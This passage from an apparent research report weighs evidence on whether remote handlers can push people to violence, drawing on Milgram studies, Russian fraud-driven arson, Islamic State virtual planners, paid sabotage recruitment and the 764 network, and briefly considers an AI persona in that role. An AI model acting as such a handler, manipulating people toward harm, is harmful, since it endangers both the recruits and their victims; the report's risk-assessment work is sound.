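The last row shows that hardly anyone wanted to give severe shocks. When the experimenter left the room and gave instructions by telephone, obedience fell to about a third of its usual level. Some participants told him they were raising the voltage but kept pressing a low switch. When people refused over the telephone, he could sometimes get them to resume by returning to the room.

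Ethics rules now prevent anyone from repeating the full procedure. In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Jerry Burger stopped at 150 volts, the point where the actor first demands to be let out, because 79% of Milgram's participants who went past it had continued to the end. In Burger's study, 28 of 40 people (70%) were ready to go on, compared with 33 of 40 (82.5%) at the same point in Milgram's. Burger had screened out people who might find it too stressful. His result is good evidence that people still obey in this setting, but we can only infer from it how many would reach 450 volts.

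Critics have long suspected that participants saw through the deception. In Milgram's follow-up questionnaire, 56% said they had fully believed the shocks were painful, and another 24% had some doubts but thought they probably were. People who believed the actor was in pain were more likely to refuse, according to an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant that Perry, Brannigan and colleagues examined in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020). The 65% figure therefore probably overstates how many people would knowingly hurt someone this badly.

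Doubt probably does not explain all of the obedience, however. Sheridan and King, in *Obedience to Authority with an Authentic Victim* (1972), had students give real shocks to a puppy they could see, and 20 of 26 obeyed to the end. And the Russian arsonists knew their fires were real.

### Orders and shared purposes

Milgram thought that people who obey stop feeling responsible and come to see themselves as instruments of the authority. In *Contesting the "Nature" of Conformity* (2012), Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter's scientific purpose and thought they were doing something worthwhile. One finding from Burger's recordings supports this view. The experimenter had four set replies for people who hesitated, and nobody continued after hearing the last one, which was a plain order ("You have no other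 choice, you must go on").

The callers' stories fit this view well. The callers seldom relied on an order alone, but told people they were catching thieves. At her trial, 66-year-old Zhumagul Kurbanova still said she had wanted the fraudsters jailed so that others wouldn't suffer. Vaitzel's case is a counterexample, because he rejected the story and gave in after the threats. Haslam and Reicher's theory is about willing followers and does not cover someone who acts because he fears for his family.

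### Robots giving orders

A few researchers have replaced the experimenter with a robot. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues asked people to rename computer files for up to 80 minutes, a task so dull that most wanted to stop. Six of 13 people continued to the end when a small humanoid robot urged them on, compared with 12 of 14 when a human did.

Grzyb, Maj and Doliński came closer to Milgram's design in *Obedience to Robot* (2023). A humanoid robot told participants to give another person electric shocks, and 90% pressed all ten switches, about the same share as with a human experimenter. The tenth switch corresponds to 150 volts in Milgram's experiment, so the study did not test the range in which many of his participants refused.

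These trials are small, and they may measure trust in universities more than trust in robots. A participant can reasonably assume that researchers approved whatever the robot says and would step in if somebody were in danger. The robots were also in the room, and neither trial tests whether people would obey a disembodied AI persona without an institution's backing.

### Why callers succeeded at a distance

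Authority weakens considerably over the telephone, but callers could still get people to commit arson, probably in large part because they reached so many. The Bank of Russia recorded an average of 299,361 fraudulent transfers a quarter in 2024, or about 1.2 million in the year, which is roughly 13,000 for each of the 92 attacks Mediazona counted. Most of the victims were presumably never asked to commit arson, and some transfers did not begin with a call. Even so, the callers could fail with nearly everyone and still produce that many attacks. The Russian totals are therefore compatible with distance weakening authority as much as it did in Milgram's telephone condition, where 9 of 40 people obeyed.

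The callers' reach seems to have shrunk recently but remains wide. Ведомости's *С начала года 63% россиян столкнулись с попытками телефонного мошенничества* (2026) reports that 63% of Russians had encountered attempted telephone fraud in 2026, down 25 percentage points from 2025. The callers' labour may limit them more than their reach does, because one target can take many conversations. According to Small Wars Journal, AI translation and voice tools are likely to reduce the need for fluent speakers.

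Losing money may also have made people easier to push. Someone who has handed over their savings has a strong reason to hope the caller is genuine, because otherwise the money is gone. But these people may have been unusually compliant from the start, since anyone who reaches the demand for arson has usually obeyed several earlier instructions. Losing money can't be necessary, because Mediazona found one woman, Tuaita Shamsudinova, who set a fire without having transferred anything. She realised afterwards that the caller had lied to her.

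Deception probably explains better than either the loss or the filter how people with no wish to hurt anyone could take part. Milgram's participants heard a man protest and demand to be released, whereas the arsonists mostly saw a building and believed that the fire would help to catch criminals. Milgram's results suggest that distance from the victim matters, since obedience more than halved as the victim moved from another room to within reach. The arsonists were far from any victim, although the callers were far away too.

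Callers also kept up the pressure for days or weeks, while Milgram's sessions took about an hour. They often stayed on the line during the attack, and they asked many people to film it. Filming made it hard to pretend to obey, as some of Milgram's participants did when they received instructions by telephone. Valeria Zotova, one of the defendants in Memorial's report, also planned to pretend, by sending her supposed Ukrainian contact photographs of herself outside a building instead of burning it. Police arrested her anyway, and a court sentenced her to six years.

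Two hospital studies also suggest that giving orders by telephone is not the main obstacle to obedience. Hofling, Brotzman and colleagues (1966), in *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships*, had an unknown doctor telephone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one set out to give it before an observer stopped them. Rank and Jacobson (1977), in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*, repeated the experiment with a drug the nurses knew and let them consult colleagues. Only 2 of 18 complied. The orders came by telephone in both studies, but the nurses in the second knew enough to be suspicious and had someone to ask. The Russian callers tried to keep their targets from consulting anyone, though Degtereva and Romanovskaya show that a second opinion can come too late.

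## Recruiters who direct attackers from a distance

A remote recruiter wants a real attack and contacts recruits by message, without ever meeting them. In principle, these cases avoid two weaknesses of stings, because no police officer supplies the weapon and nobody stages the attack. They are also closer than most stings to what an AI persona could do, since many remote recruiters have little to offer except messages. The callers behind the Russian arson attacks also worked remotely, but they mostly deceived people about the purpose of the act. Most of the recruits below knew roughly what they were agreeing to do, though not always for whom.

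### Islamic State's online planners

From about 2014, Islamic State members in Syria and a few other places began using private messages to guide supporters in the West through plots. Researchers call these members virtual planners or virtual entrepreneurs. HSToday, a security news site, defines a plot as virtually planned if the attackers have sustained online contact with operatives who encourage, instruct or advise them, but no physical connection such as having trained with the group. War on the Rocks reports that most of the supporters had never met their planners. The best-known planner, Junaid Hussain, was a former hacker from Britain. He was one of about a dozen English speakers doing this work from Raqqa until an airstrike killed him in August 2015.

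In the United States, 38 plots and attacks inspired by Islamic State came to light between March 2014 and March 2017. In at least eight of them (21%), the plotters had exchanged messages with a planner. Three of the plotters died, but none of the eight plots killed anyone else. Planners were more active in Europe, where 19 of 38 plots between 2014 and October 2016 included online instruction. In the clearest fatal case, two teenagers murdered an 85-year-old priest in northern France. But the vast majority of the deaths in those years came from attacks by teams that Islamic State had trained and sent, and from the Nice truck attack, whose perpetrator had no known contact with a planner.

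*“Virtual Planners” in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* (Cragin and Weil, 2018) also found that virtually planned attacks in Europe and the United States were less successful than those by foreign fighters, meaning people who had joined the group abroad. A comparison with people who acted without direction is more useful for estimating a handler's effect. Lawfare reports that over about five years the authorities halted 58% of 363 attempted attacks by sympathisers whom the group had only inspired, and 69% of those that plotters overseas orchestrated.

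Planners could still increase the number of attacks even if they made each attempt more likely to fail. At these rates, they would have to raise the number of attempts by more than about a third (42/31 ≈ 1.35) before more attacks went ahead. The comparison is rough because planners may have favoured more ambitious plots, and because messages to a known terrorist attract police attention that a sympathiser acting alone avoids. GNET's *Offline Versus Online Radicalisation* (2022) found that people radicalised online, who did not necessarily have a planner, were almost eight times more likely to fail than to succeed.

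### What the planners added

Planners sometimes steered supporters who wanted to go abroad towards attacks at home. Munir Abdulkader, a 21-year-old in Ohio, and Emanuel Lutchman, a 25-year-old in New York State, both wanted to join Islamic State overseas. Abdulkader found Hussain online and wrote to him. When they decided that going to an airport had become too dangerous, Hussain directed him towards a domestic attack, named a soldier for him to kill and suggested a police station as the next target. Lutchman found contact details for another planner, Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, in an Islamic State document. Al-Sudani told him that he first had to prove himself with an attack in the United States, and proposed New Year's Eve.

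Others wanted permission. Munther Omar Saleh, from New York, asked Hussain whether a friend could legitimately die while attacking a police car, and Hussain said yes. When the FBI came to search the friend's house, the friend repeatedly stabbed at an agent, whose body armour stopped the knife.

Material help was rare and mostly poor. Al-Sudani arranged for $700 to reach Mohamed Jalloh, a former National Guardsman in Virginia. In India, planners worked on a small group for 17 months and supplied two rusty pistols and 20 unusable bullets. The main exception was a 2017 plot in Sydney, in which operatives sent explosives and bomb parts from Turkey. The plotters built a working bomb but abandoned their plan to put it on an airliner. Their recruiter, however, was their own brother, an Islamic State commander in Syria, rather than a stranger they had met online.

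Planners also had little control over what people did with their advice. Usaamah Rahim, from Boston, discussed with Hussain a plan to kill the organiser of a Muhammad cartoon contest, but then said he couldn't wait and would attack police officers instead. Officers shot him dead when he came at them with a knife. According to his own lawyers' sentencing papers, Abdul Raheem Ali-Skelton, from Minnesota, had been talking to Islamic State members for months when Hussain and a colleague asked him to carry out an attack, and he refused. His refusal is probably on record only because he was in court for lying about the contact.

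In most of the American plots, FBI informants or undercover agents were also in touch with the plotters. All three of Lutchman's supposed accomplices worked for the FBI, and they provided the $40 he needed for a machete and other supplies. Al-Sudani unwittingly put Jalloh in contact with an informant. This makes it hard to separate the influence of a planner in Syria from that of an informant who could meet the plotter in person.

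The attack in Garland, Texas, in May 2015 went furthest. Elton Simpson and Nadir Soofi brought six guns to a cartoon contest and wounded a security officer before a policeman shot both men. According to the FBI, one of the gunmen had exchanged 109 messages with a terrorist overseas that day, but investigators could not read them. Even in this case, an undercover FBI agent had encouraged at least one of the gunmen a few days earlier.

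### Sabotage for hire in Europe

Recruiters working for Russia have relied far more on money. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), by ICCT, a counterterrorism research centre in The Hague, counts 151 incidents in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026. They range from graffiti and arson to parcel bombs and a plot to kill a dissident. The researchers identified 172 perpetrators, about 95% of whom had no formal link to Russian intelligence.

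Recruits often began with simple jobs for very small sums, then moved on to bigger jobs for more money, sometimes ending in major arson or explosives attacks. According to DW, which covered an earlier count by the same team, graffiti could pay as little as a few euros, while attempts to attack critical infrastructure paid far more. About half of the 172 travelled to another country for the job, and most of those who did received only a few hundred euros. RUSI's *How money drives Russia’s sabotage campaign in Europe* (2026) likewise concludes that these people sign up for money, not ideology.

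Twenty-six of the perpetrators (15%) clearly supported the Kremlin. ICCT describes them as acting out of conviction, but also writes that payment motivated all but one of the recruits with pro-Kremlin sympathies. Most of them probably had both motives, and the records can't show whether either alone would have been enough to make them act.

Personal ties were common in these cases, and a target who was alone and heard only from a stranger was not typical. Roughly 90% of the perpetrators acted with at least one other person. Friends did much of the recruiting among the youngest, eleven of whom were under 18. Ukrainian refugees from occupied areas often heard from someone they had known before the war who now worked for Russian military intelligence.

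Handlers could also change the story to suit the audience. After one hired arsonist failed, they advertised a bounty for the same house in a white supremacist Telegram group, falsely claiming that people of colour lived there.

In the earlier count that DW reports, recruits carried out 89 attacks and the authorities foiled 21, so about 81% went ahead. The true share is lower because intelligence services don't disclose every plot they stop. Many of the jobs were much easier than an Islamic State attack. Kinga Redlowska, an expert on illicit finance whom RUSI quotes in *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), says that even failed attacks serve Russia by creating fear and draining security resources. A handler who wants those effects has less need to push anyone towards killing.

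Some recruits did accept a high risk of killing people. In November 2025 three Ukrainians blew up a railway line in eastern Poland to derail trains, and one train narrowly missed the damaged track. But one of the three reportedly had a long relationship with Russian intelligence and had already taken part in a failed attack on a factory, so a few messages had not turned him into a bomber.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in May 2026 Poland's internal security service described a shift from individual recruits to professional networks. Either the amateurs had disappointed their handlers or the police had become better at catching them. ICCT gives no figure for people who turned a job down, so its data can't show how often the offers worked.

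### Israelis recruited for Iran

Iran has tried similar methods in Israel and asked for murder much sooner. The Washington Institute's *Spy Versus Spy* documents 31 plots between 2013 and 2025 by Israelis whom Iran had recruited, mostly online. More than 45 people took part, and at least 20 of the plots involved some payment. In 25 plots, the Israelis knew or suspected they were working for Iran, though many told themselves that their actions fell short of real espionage.

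Later counts are higher, but they measure different things. Prosecutors indicted 25 people in 2025 for spying for Iran, according to the Jerusalem Post, which cites the annual report of Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service. International Business Times UK's *At Least 60 Israelis Have Now Been Charged With Spying for Iran* gives a cumulative count of people charged. New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper Haaretz, which found at least 70 arrests. Nearly all the suspects were poor or marginalised, and none seemed to have an ideological motive.

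The first jobs were often trivial, such as photographing a product in a supermarket or filming a street corner. From mid-2024 handlers also asked for arson and killings, and some recruits were discussing murder plots within nine days of first contact. None of those plots succeeded, and the authorities say they stopped several at the last minute.

If the charges against them are accurate, only a month of messages and a large promised payment got two young Israelis to agree to murder a stranger. According to Ynet's *Israelis face espionage charges of spying for Iran, in court indictment*, prosecutors say that Yoni Segal, 18, and a 20-year-old friend from Tiberias made first contact in mid-May 2025 with agents posing as left-wing protesters, and began with minor propaganda tasks. JNS reports that they went on to film shopping malls and hospitals, and that the handlers promised them hundreds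 of thousands of shekels and a new life in Iran if they carried out an assassination. Police arrested them on 15 June as they prepared to go abroad for weapons training. They did not yet know whom they were supposed to kill, and nobody knows whether they would have gone through with it.

Others stopped earlier. Moti Maman, a businessman who met Iranian officials in person, told them that the prime minister and other senior figures were too well protected to attack. Ynet's *Spies among us* reports that the conversation then turned to easier targets. The Iranians also allegedly told Maman to intimidate Israelis who had taken assignments and not completed them. This suggests that enough recruits were stalling for the handlers to consider threats, though threats otherwise seem to have mattered much less than money.

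JNS separately reports that many Israelis who received suspicious messages did not reply and alerted the authorities, but it gives no number. A commentator quoted by Iran International says a 1% success rate from a thousand messages would satisfy Tehran. That figure is an illustration, and nobody has published a measured rate.

Iran now also advertises for attackers more openly. *Iran Expands Handala Brand to Physical Threats* (2026), a report by the security company Recorded Future, attributes several online personas to Iran's intelligence ministry and finds that the ministry has used them to solicit physical attacks on American and Israeli targets.

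### Online networks that coerce minors

The network known as 764 operates without state backing and rewards its recruits mainly with status. A 15-year-old in Texas founded it in 2020, and it belongs to a looser set of groups called The Com. NCITE (2025), a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, reports that 764's victims are typically between 11 and 17 and that most perpetrators are under 25. Members win a child's trust, obtain compromising material and use it to make further demands. *Prosecuting 764*, by Rottweiler, Harms and colleagues, describes federal cases in which these demands included self-harm and cruelty to animals. The Justice Department says members also groom victims towards violence against others.

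Investigators have found many more cases recently. ABC7 Chicago's *FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to violent online network '764'* gives the count for May 2025, and NCITE reports more than 350 in December, though that total includes similar groups. Some of the increase must reflect greater police attention. By May 2026, police had arrested at least 295 people linked to The Com in 33 countries. Those arrested had harmed thousands of victims, and at least 22 people had died. These totals include many kinds of crime, so they don't show how many people committed violence because someone else coerced them.

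Two Swedish cases come closest to showing that. In September 2024 a 14-year-old boy stabbed an elderly man in a Stockholm suburb and streamed the attack to people in the network. He told investigators that an older member calling himself Chai had blackmailed him into it and reassured him that he was too young to face serious consequences. He had been in the network for two or three years and described it as one of the only places where he had felt he belonged. A court found he had committed attempted murder.

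In January 2025 another 14-year-old stabbed and badly wounded a woman who was walking her dog in Borås. He had offered to slash tyres to join the group, but the group rejected this as insufficient and told him to attack a person. Viewers urged him on as he streamed the attack. He said afterwards that he had felt under pressure and had wanted to belong.

Both boys had an obvious reason to blame other people, and courts have not always accepted such claims. A New Zealand judge rejected a young man's claim that 764 had coerced him, because his messages showed that he wanted to become famous for violence. But in the Borås case, chat records show the group refusing the lesser crime, which is unusually direct evidence that other people raised the level of violence.

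A target can be both victim and offender. ABC7 Chicago reports that police arrested a former honour-roll student in Connecticut for helping a 764 follower overseas direct bomb threats at her town. Images on her devices suggested that the network had also exploited her.

Most court cases don't address remote causation, because prosecutors have easier charges available. The leader of 764, for example, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiracy to sexually exploit minors, according to ABC News' *Leader of extremist '764' network pleads guilty to sexually exploiting children* (2026). But in May 2026 Swedish prosecutors charged Chai, now 18, with 77 offences, including attempted murder, and they see the trial as a test of whether someone can commit serious violence through other people online.

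### Whether small tasks lead to larger ones

Recruiters in all three of the later campaigns asked for more over time. The small tasks may have made people willing to do the larger ones, since a recruit who has taken money from a hostile state or sent compromising material has something to lose by stopping. But the same pattern would appear if the small tasks only filtered out people who were unwilling to go further.

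Suppose 1,000 people accept a graffiti job, 100 of them later accept an arson job, and ten of those agree to attack a person. The police file on each of the ten would show a steady escalation, even if all ten would have agreed to the attack on the first day. Pay also usually rose with the difficulty of the job, so a man who refuses to burn a warehouse for €20 but agrees for €2,000 may not have changed.

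The speed of some Iranian cases supports the filter explanation, since nine days leaves little time for gradual change. All Israel News' *Over the past two years, Tehran tried to build a spy ring* reports that Israeli authorities thought the handlers were too impatient, and contrasts them with Israel, which spent years preparing its agents in Iran. If that is right, slower escalation would have produced more violence. But the handlers may also have failed because Israeli agencies were watching closely, and because the assassinations they asked for are harder to carry out than most of the sabotage in Europe.

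The Borås case fits gradual pressure better. The boy had proposed a crime against property, and the group withheld membership until he attacked a person. To find out how common this is, researchers would need to know how many other children got the same demand and logged off.

### Whether the recruits were already committed

Many recruits looked for a recruiter themselves, so the recruiter may have added little. Simpson had tried to join the armed group al-Shabaab in Somalia in 2009, years before he wrote to anyone in Islamic State. Justin Sullivan, another of Hussain's contacts, murdered a neighbour in December 2014, six months before the FBI arrested him for planning a mass shooting. Dylan Earl, whose group burned down a London warehouse holding equipment for Ukraine, approached Russian intelligence himself. Of the 38 American plots inspired by Islamic State, 30 had no known planner, so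 a planner was not necessary.

People who look for a recruiter are committed to something, but often not to an attack. Abdulkader and Lutchman wanted to emigrate. Some people in their position turn to violence at home unprompted, and people who had failed to reach a conflict zone carried out about 10% of all inspired attacks after July 2014. The share of failed travellers who go on to attack is probably much smaller. Ali-Skelton talked to Islamic State for months and still refused when a planner asked for violence.

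The objection is weakest for people who acted for pay. Someone who burns a stranger's warehouse for a few hundred euros would almost certainly not have burned it for nothing. Some of these recruits might have committed other crimes instead, since 44 of the 172 perpetrators ICCT studied already had a criminal record. But most of the specific attacks would not have happened without an offer from someone, so hired sabotage is the best evidence here that a remote handler can cause additional attacks. However, it is evidence about payment more than persuasion, and most of the attacks damaged property.

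A better test of whether Islamic State's planners caused attacks would be whether the total number of plots fell after planners were killed. Airstrikes killed three of the most influential English-speaking planners in 2015 and another in 2016, and the number of American plots with a planner fell from six to one between those years. If the planners had only attached themselves to people who were already plotting, the total should have stayed about the same. Even a fall in the total would be ambiguous, because Islamic State was losing territory and appeal over the same months.

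## From radical belief to violent action: estimating the handler's effect

Most people who come to think that violence is justified never commit any, so a handler who persuades someone of this may cause no additional violence. Handlers may also cause violence without arguing about it, as the Russian callers and the recruiters of paid saboteurs did. Research on radicalisation and on ordinary behaviour gives a rough idea of how often a change of mind leads to action. The cases above also allow three very uncertain estimates of a handler's effect.

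### Opinion and action

The psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, describe opinion and action as two separate pyramids. The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about a cause, through those who sympathise with it and those who think it justifies violence, to those who feel personally obliged to fight for it. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law, to those who attack civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and a high position in one does not imply a high position in the other.

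In polls, at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. McCauley and Moskalenko calculate that this is about 50,000 adults in each country, of whom "perhaps hundreds" have acted. If 500 had acted, that would be 1%, which fits their statement that 99% of people with radical ideas never act. The true share who act is probably below 1%, because some of those who acted did not hold radical opinions.

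Part of this gap may come from the polls. Respondents risk nothing by answering "sometimes justified", and they may have a foreign war in mind rather than an attack at home. Stated readiness for violence is also far more common than violence itself. *Two classes of political activists* (Pavlović, Moskalenko and McCauley, 2022) surveyed 530 American undergraduates and 670 prisoners, and classed 12% of the students and 20% of the prisoners as "Radicals" based on their answers. Far fewer than 12% of students commit political violence. Similarly, *QAnon* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2021) argues that the conspiracy theory poses a relatively small threat of radical action even though millions of Americans share its beliefs.

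People can also act without holding radical ideas. McCauley and Moskalenko list revenge, status, love for someone already involved and escape from personal problems among the motives. They add that losing social connections makes people more open to new companions and ideas, which strengthens the other motives. A handler can use most of these motives without changing anyone's politics. The boy in Borås, for example, wanted to belong to a group.

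One study they describe compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 non-violent Muslims who held radical views. Many people in both groups felt excluded and distrusted the government. The non-violent radicals were more likely to have joined political protests, gone to university and had a job. The terrorists had often been exposed to peer pressure and a code of honour in which violence brought status. This is weak evidence because the comparison group was small, but it suggests that the company people keep and their circumstances matter at least as much as their grievances.

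McCauley and Moskalenko have since called for more research on what people believe the wider public thinks. In *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (2026), they say perceived mass opinion can encourage or discourage political violence. A handler is one person but can claim to speak for many, as Islamic State's planners did when supporters asked them for permission.

### Risk factors for belief and for violence

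The largest review of risk factors, *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021), combined 127 studies from 20 wealthy countries. It looked separately at radical attitudes, meaning support for political violence; intentions, meaning willingness to take part in it; and behaviour, which includes lesser political violence as well as terrorism. The table gives average correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

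| Risk factor | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical attitudes | – | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Deviant or radical peers | 0.17 | – | 0.30 |
| Criminal history | 0.29 | – | 0.35 |
| Thrill-seeking | 0.31 | – | 0.19 |
| Anger | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.20 (not significant) |
| Unemployment | 0.05 | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.19 |

Radical attitudes correlate more strongly with intentions than with behaviour. Their correlation with behaviour is 0.30, so they account for only about 9% of the variation in it. Some factors that are hardly related to belief matter more for action, notably unemployment. Recent job loss has a correlation of 0.37 with behaviour, which fits the Newburgh case, where Cromitie called the informant back after losing his job. Previous imprisonment has the strongest correlation with behaviour, at 0.63, but that figure is based on two samples.

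Online contact with extremists, the closest of these measures to having a remote handler, has a correlation of 0.31 with radical behaviour, also from two samples. As with gangs, the correlation could reflect selection as well as influence, and most of the studies cannot separate the two because they measured everything at one time. Wolfowicz and colleagues also say that under 1% of people with radical beliefs ever act on them, but they cite McCauley and Moskalenko for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

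Many risk factors overlap. An angry person is also likely to feel mistreated. In *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions* (2026), Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues tested the twelve strongest correlates of radical intentions against each other in surveys of 10,407 people in 40 countries. Three were consistently associated with radical intentions after accounting for the others: finding moral justifications for violence, an obsessive attachment to a cause, and a sense that one's group suffers discrimination.

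A handler could plausibly work on all three. In British Columbia, for example, the police quashed Nuttall and Korody's doubts about whether their faith justified an attack. But the surveys measured only willingness to use violence, and Bélanger and colleagues note that earlier studies of radical intentions included nobody with a verified history of political violence. So they also questioned 80 jihadists in Spanish prisons. Moral justification and obsessive attachment were still associated with willingness to use violence, while the result for discrimination was weaker and less certain. The study measured the prisoners' current willingness, so it doesn't show what originally led them to act.

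### How far a changed intention changes behaviour

Experiments on ordinary behaviour are better evidence about cause and effect, because researchers randomly assign people to an attempt to change their intentions. *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combines 47 experiments in which the attempt changed people's intentions. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) summarises that review and two later ones. All three reviews express changes in standard deviations, a measure of how much people normally differ from each other.

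| Review | Experiments | Behaviour studied | Change in intention | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran | 47 | Various | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau | 11 | Physical activity | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and colleagues | 25 | Physical activity or healthy eating | 0.64 | 0.41 |

Behaviour changed by between a third and two-thirds as much as intention, and even that may exaggerate what intentions contribute. Webb and Sheeran also found 15 experiments that did not change intentions significantly (0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20. Compared with those 15, the 47 successful experiments changed intentions by 0.59 more and behaviour by only 0.16 more, a ratio of about a quarter. This figure is rough because the two sets of experiments differ in other ways, but it suggests that part of the effect came from something other than stronger intentions, such as greater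 confidence. A handler who makes a target feel capable, or who does the planning, could likewise produce action without making the target want it more.

Conner and Norman describe several conditions that weaken the link between intention and behaviour. In one study the correlation was 0.60 for people with stable intentions and 0.27 for people whose intentions fluctuated. Intentions also predict behaviour less well when the goal is difficult or conflicts with other goals. An attack is difficult and conflicts with most of a person's other goals, so the ratios in the table are probably too high for violence.

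Experiments on attitudes give a similar result. In 87 trials that changed people's attitudes by 0.47 on average, behaviour changed by 0.38. Interventions that encouraged people to start doing something worked better than those that asked them to stop. This would be slightly worrying if it also held for violence, but nobody has tested that.

### Lone attackers

Even for people who attack alone, belief may not lead directly to violence. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that there are two types. Some, like school attackers and assassins, have a grievance, weak social ties, mental health problems (especially depression) and experience with weapons outside the military, and they plan the attack. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, is their example. Others have normal social lives but feel unusually strong sympathy for people they see as victims. Clayton Waagner, who shut down abortion clinics across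 the United States with anthrax threats, turned to radical action after holding his stillborn granddaughter.

Attackers of the first type, such as Kaczynski, also seem to want escape or status, so only the second type really challenges the separation of opinion from action. Both types include people who acted without a handler, so $p_0$, the chance that someone would have acted anyway, is not zero.

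Weak social ties are a poor predictor of who will attack. In the review by Wolfowicz and colleagues, low integration into society correlates with radical behaviour at only 0.11, compared with 0.30 for having deviant or radical peers. Isolation is common, and few isolated people become violent. It may matter more because a handler can become the radical peer that an isolated person lacks.

Telling somebody about a plan is stronger evidence of danger, but still leaves a lot of doubt. The Virginia man who announced an attack on the Washington Metro had no explosives, while the Kansas man who told the FBI about his plans later attempted an attack, though with help from informants.

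### Arson attacks per person defrauded

The Russian telephone frauds allow a rough estimate for people whom nobody chose for their politics. Mediazona counted 92 attacks in 2024. According to www1.ru's *Damage from fraudulent activities in Russia increased by 36% in 2024* (2025), the Interior Ministry said that remote fraud and theft affected 448,900 people that year. Dividing one by the other gives:

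$$\frac{92}{448{,}900} \approx 0.0002$$

That is about 20 attacks per 100,000 people defrauded, or one in 4,900. The rate for 2023 is almost the same, with 89 attacks among 448,500 people affected. Hardly any of these people would otherwise have burned a public building, so nearly all of the attacks count as added acts.

The police figure leaves out people who never reported a loss. The Bank of Russia says many people who used a newer way of reporting fraud in 2025 had lost small amounts and had never gone to a bank or the police. Its own figures for 2024 are higher than the ministry's. Its *Review of Authorised Frauds* lists 821,870 card frauds against individuals, and the bank recorded about 1.2 million fraudulent transfers of all kinds. These are payments rather than people, and one person can make several.

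The Bank of Russia's annual survey suggests that the number of victims was higher still. www1.ru reports that about a third of respondents encountered some kind of financial fraud in 2024 and that "9% of them lost money". This implies that about 3 million of Russia's roughly 115 million adults lost money if "them" means those who encountered fraud, or about 10 million if it means all respondents.

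| What the 92 attacks are divided by | Number | Attacks per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| People affected, according to the Interior Ministry | 448,900 | 20 |
| Card frauds against individuals | 821,870 | 11 |
| All recorded fraudulent transfers | About 1.2 million | 8 |
| Survey, if 9% of those who met fraud lost money | About 3 million | 3 |
| Survey, if 9% of all respondents lost money | About 10 million | 1 |

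The number of attacks is less uncertain than the number of victims. Adding the 47 attacks on polling stations, which Mediazona reports separately, would raise the first figure from 20 to 31. Mediazona probably also missed some attacks, which would raise the figure further, but some attackers may have acted for pay, which would lower it.

The weakest assumption is that the number of people defrauded is a good guide to the number whom callers asked to commit arson, since contact usually ended once the money was gone. If callers asked one in ten of the 448,900 victims in the ministry's figures to commit arson, about 0.2% of those asked did so. If they asked one in a hundred, it was 2%, and if they asked one in a thousand, 20%. The estimate of 20 per 100,000 therefore can't show whether callers nearly always failed or were very persuasive.

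The wave of attacks in December 2024 suggests that the rate among people asked was well above the yearly average per victim, since callers presumably asked far more people during that wave. Sixty-five of the 92 attacks took place in 15 days. If fraud was spread evenly over the year, about 18,400 people lost money in those 15 days, which gives one attack for every 280 of them. Some of the attackers may have lost their money earlier, so this isn't a true rate either.

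The rate per call is tiny. According to www1.ru's *180 млн рублей — не предел* (2024), specialists at Sberbank, a large Russian bank, estimated that fraudsters made about 20 million call attempts a day in February and March 2024. If that pace had held all year, there would have been one arson attack for every 80 million attempts. Most of those calls presumably went unanswered or ended within seconds, so we can learn little from this rate about people who listened.

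The estimate also mostly covers attacks on property. Only three of Mediazona's 132 cases with known charges involved attempted murder or attempted assault on an officer. If the same share applied to the 92 attacks, about two would have been attempts to hurt someone, or roughly one per 200,000 of the ministry's victims. Three cases are too few for a reliable figure, and the charges may not match what the attackers intended. Still, using the arson rate would greatly overstate how often these callers got people to attack a person.

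### Sting plots that depended on the handler

We can also use stings to estimate the share of plots that would not have existed without the handler. The government proposed the crime in about 42% of the 317 informant cases that Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk studied. When the government proposed a plot, that particular plot would probably not have existed otherwise, so 42% is a reasonable low estimate.

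For a high figure, we can use their estimate that only about 5% of jihadi prosecutions with informants stopped a genuine threat. If all the other plots depended on the informant, the share would be 95%, so the range is roughly 40% to 95%. The true share may be nearer the upper end for plots to carry out attacks, because Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk found significantly more signs of entrapment in those cases than in the rest.

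Even setting aside the earlier doubts about these figures, a target whose plot came from an informant might have thought of another one later.

A stricter test would count only cases in which the government proposed the crime to someone with no earlier terrorist activity. Of the 264 cases with any sign of entrapment, the government proposed the crime in 50%, and the defendant had no earlier terrorist activity in 63%. Between 13% (50 + 63 − 100) and 50% of them therefore had both features, which is between 11% and 42% of all 317 cases. Even in these cases, the defendant might have acted without the informant, but it is less likely.

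The weakest assumption is that we can infer from the handler's behavior what the target would have done on his own. An informant under pressure to produce a case may propose a crime to someone who was about to propose one himself. This may have happened with Shah, the jazz bassist in New York.

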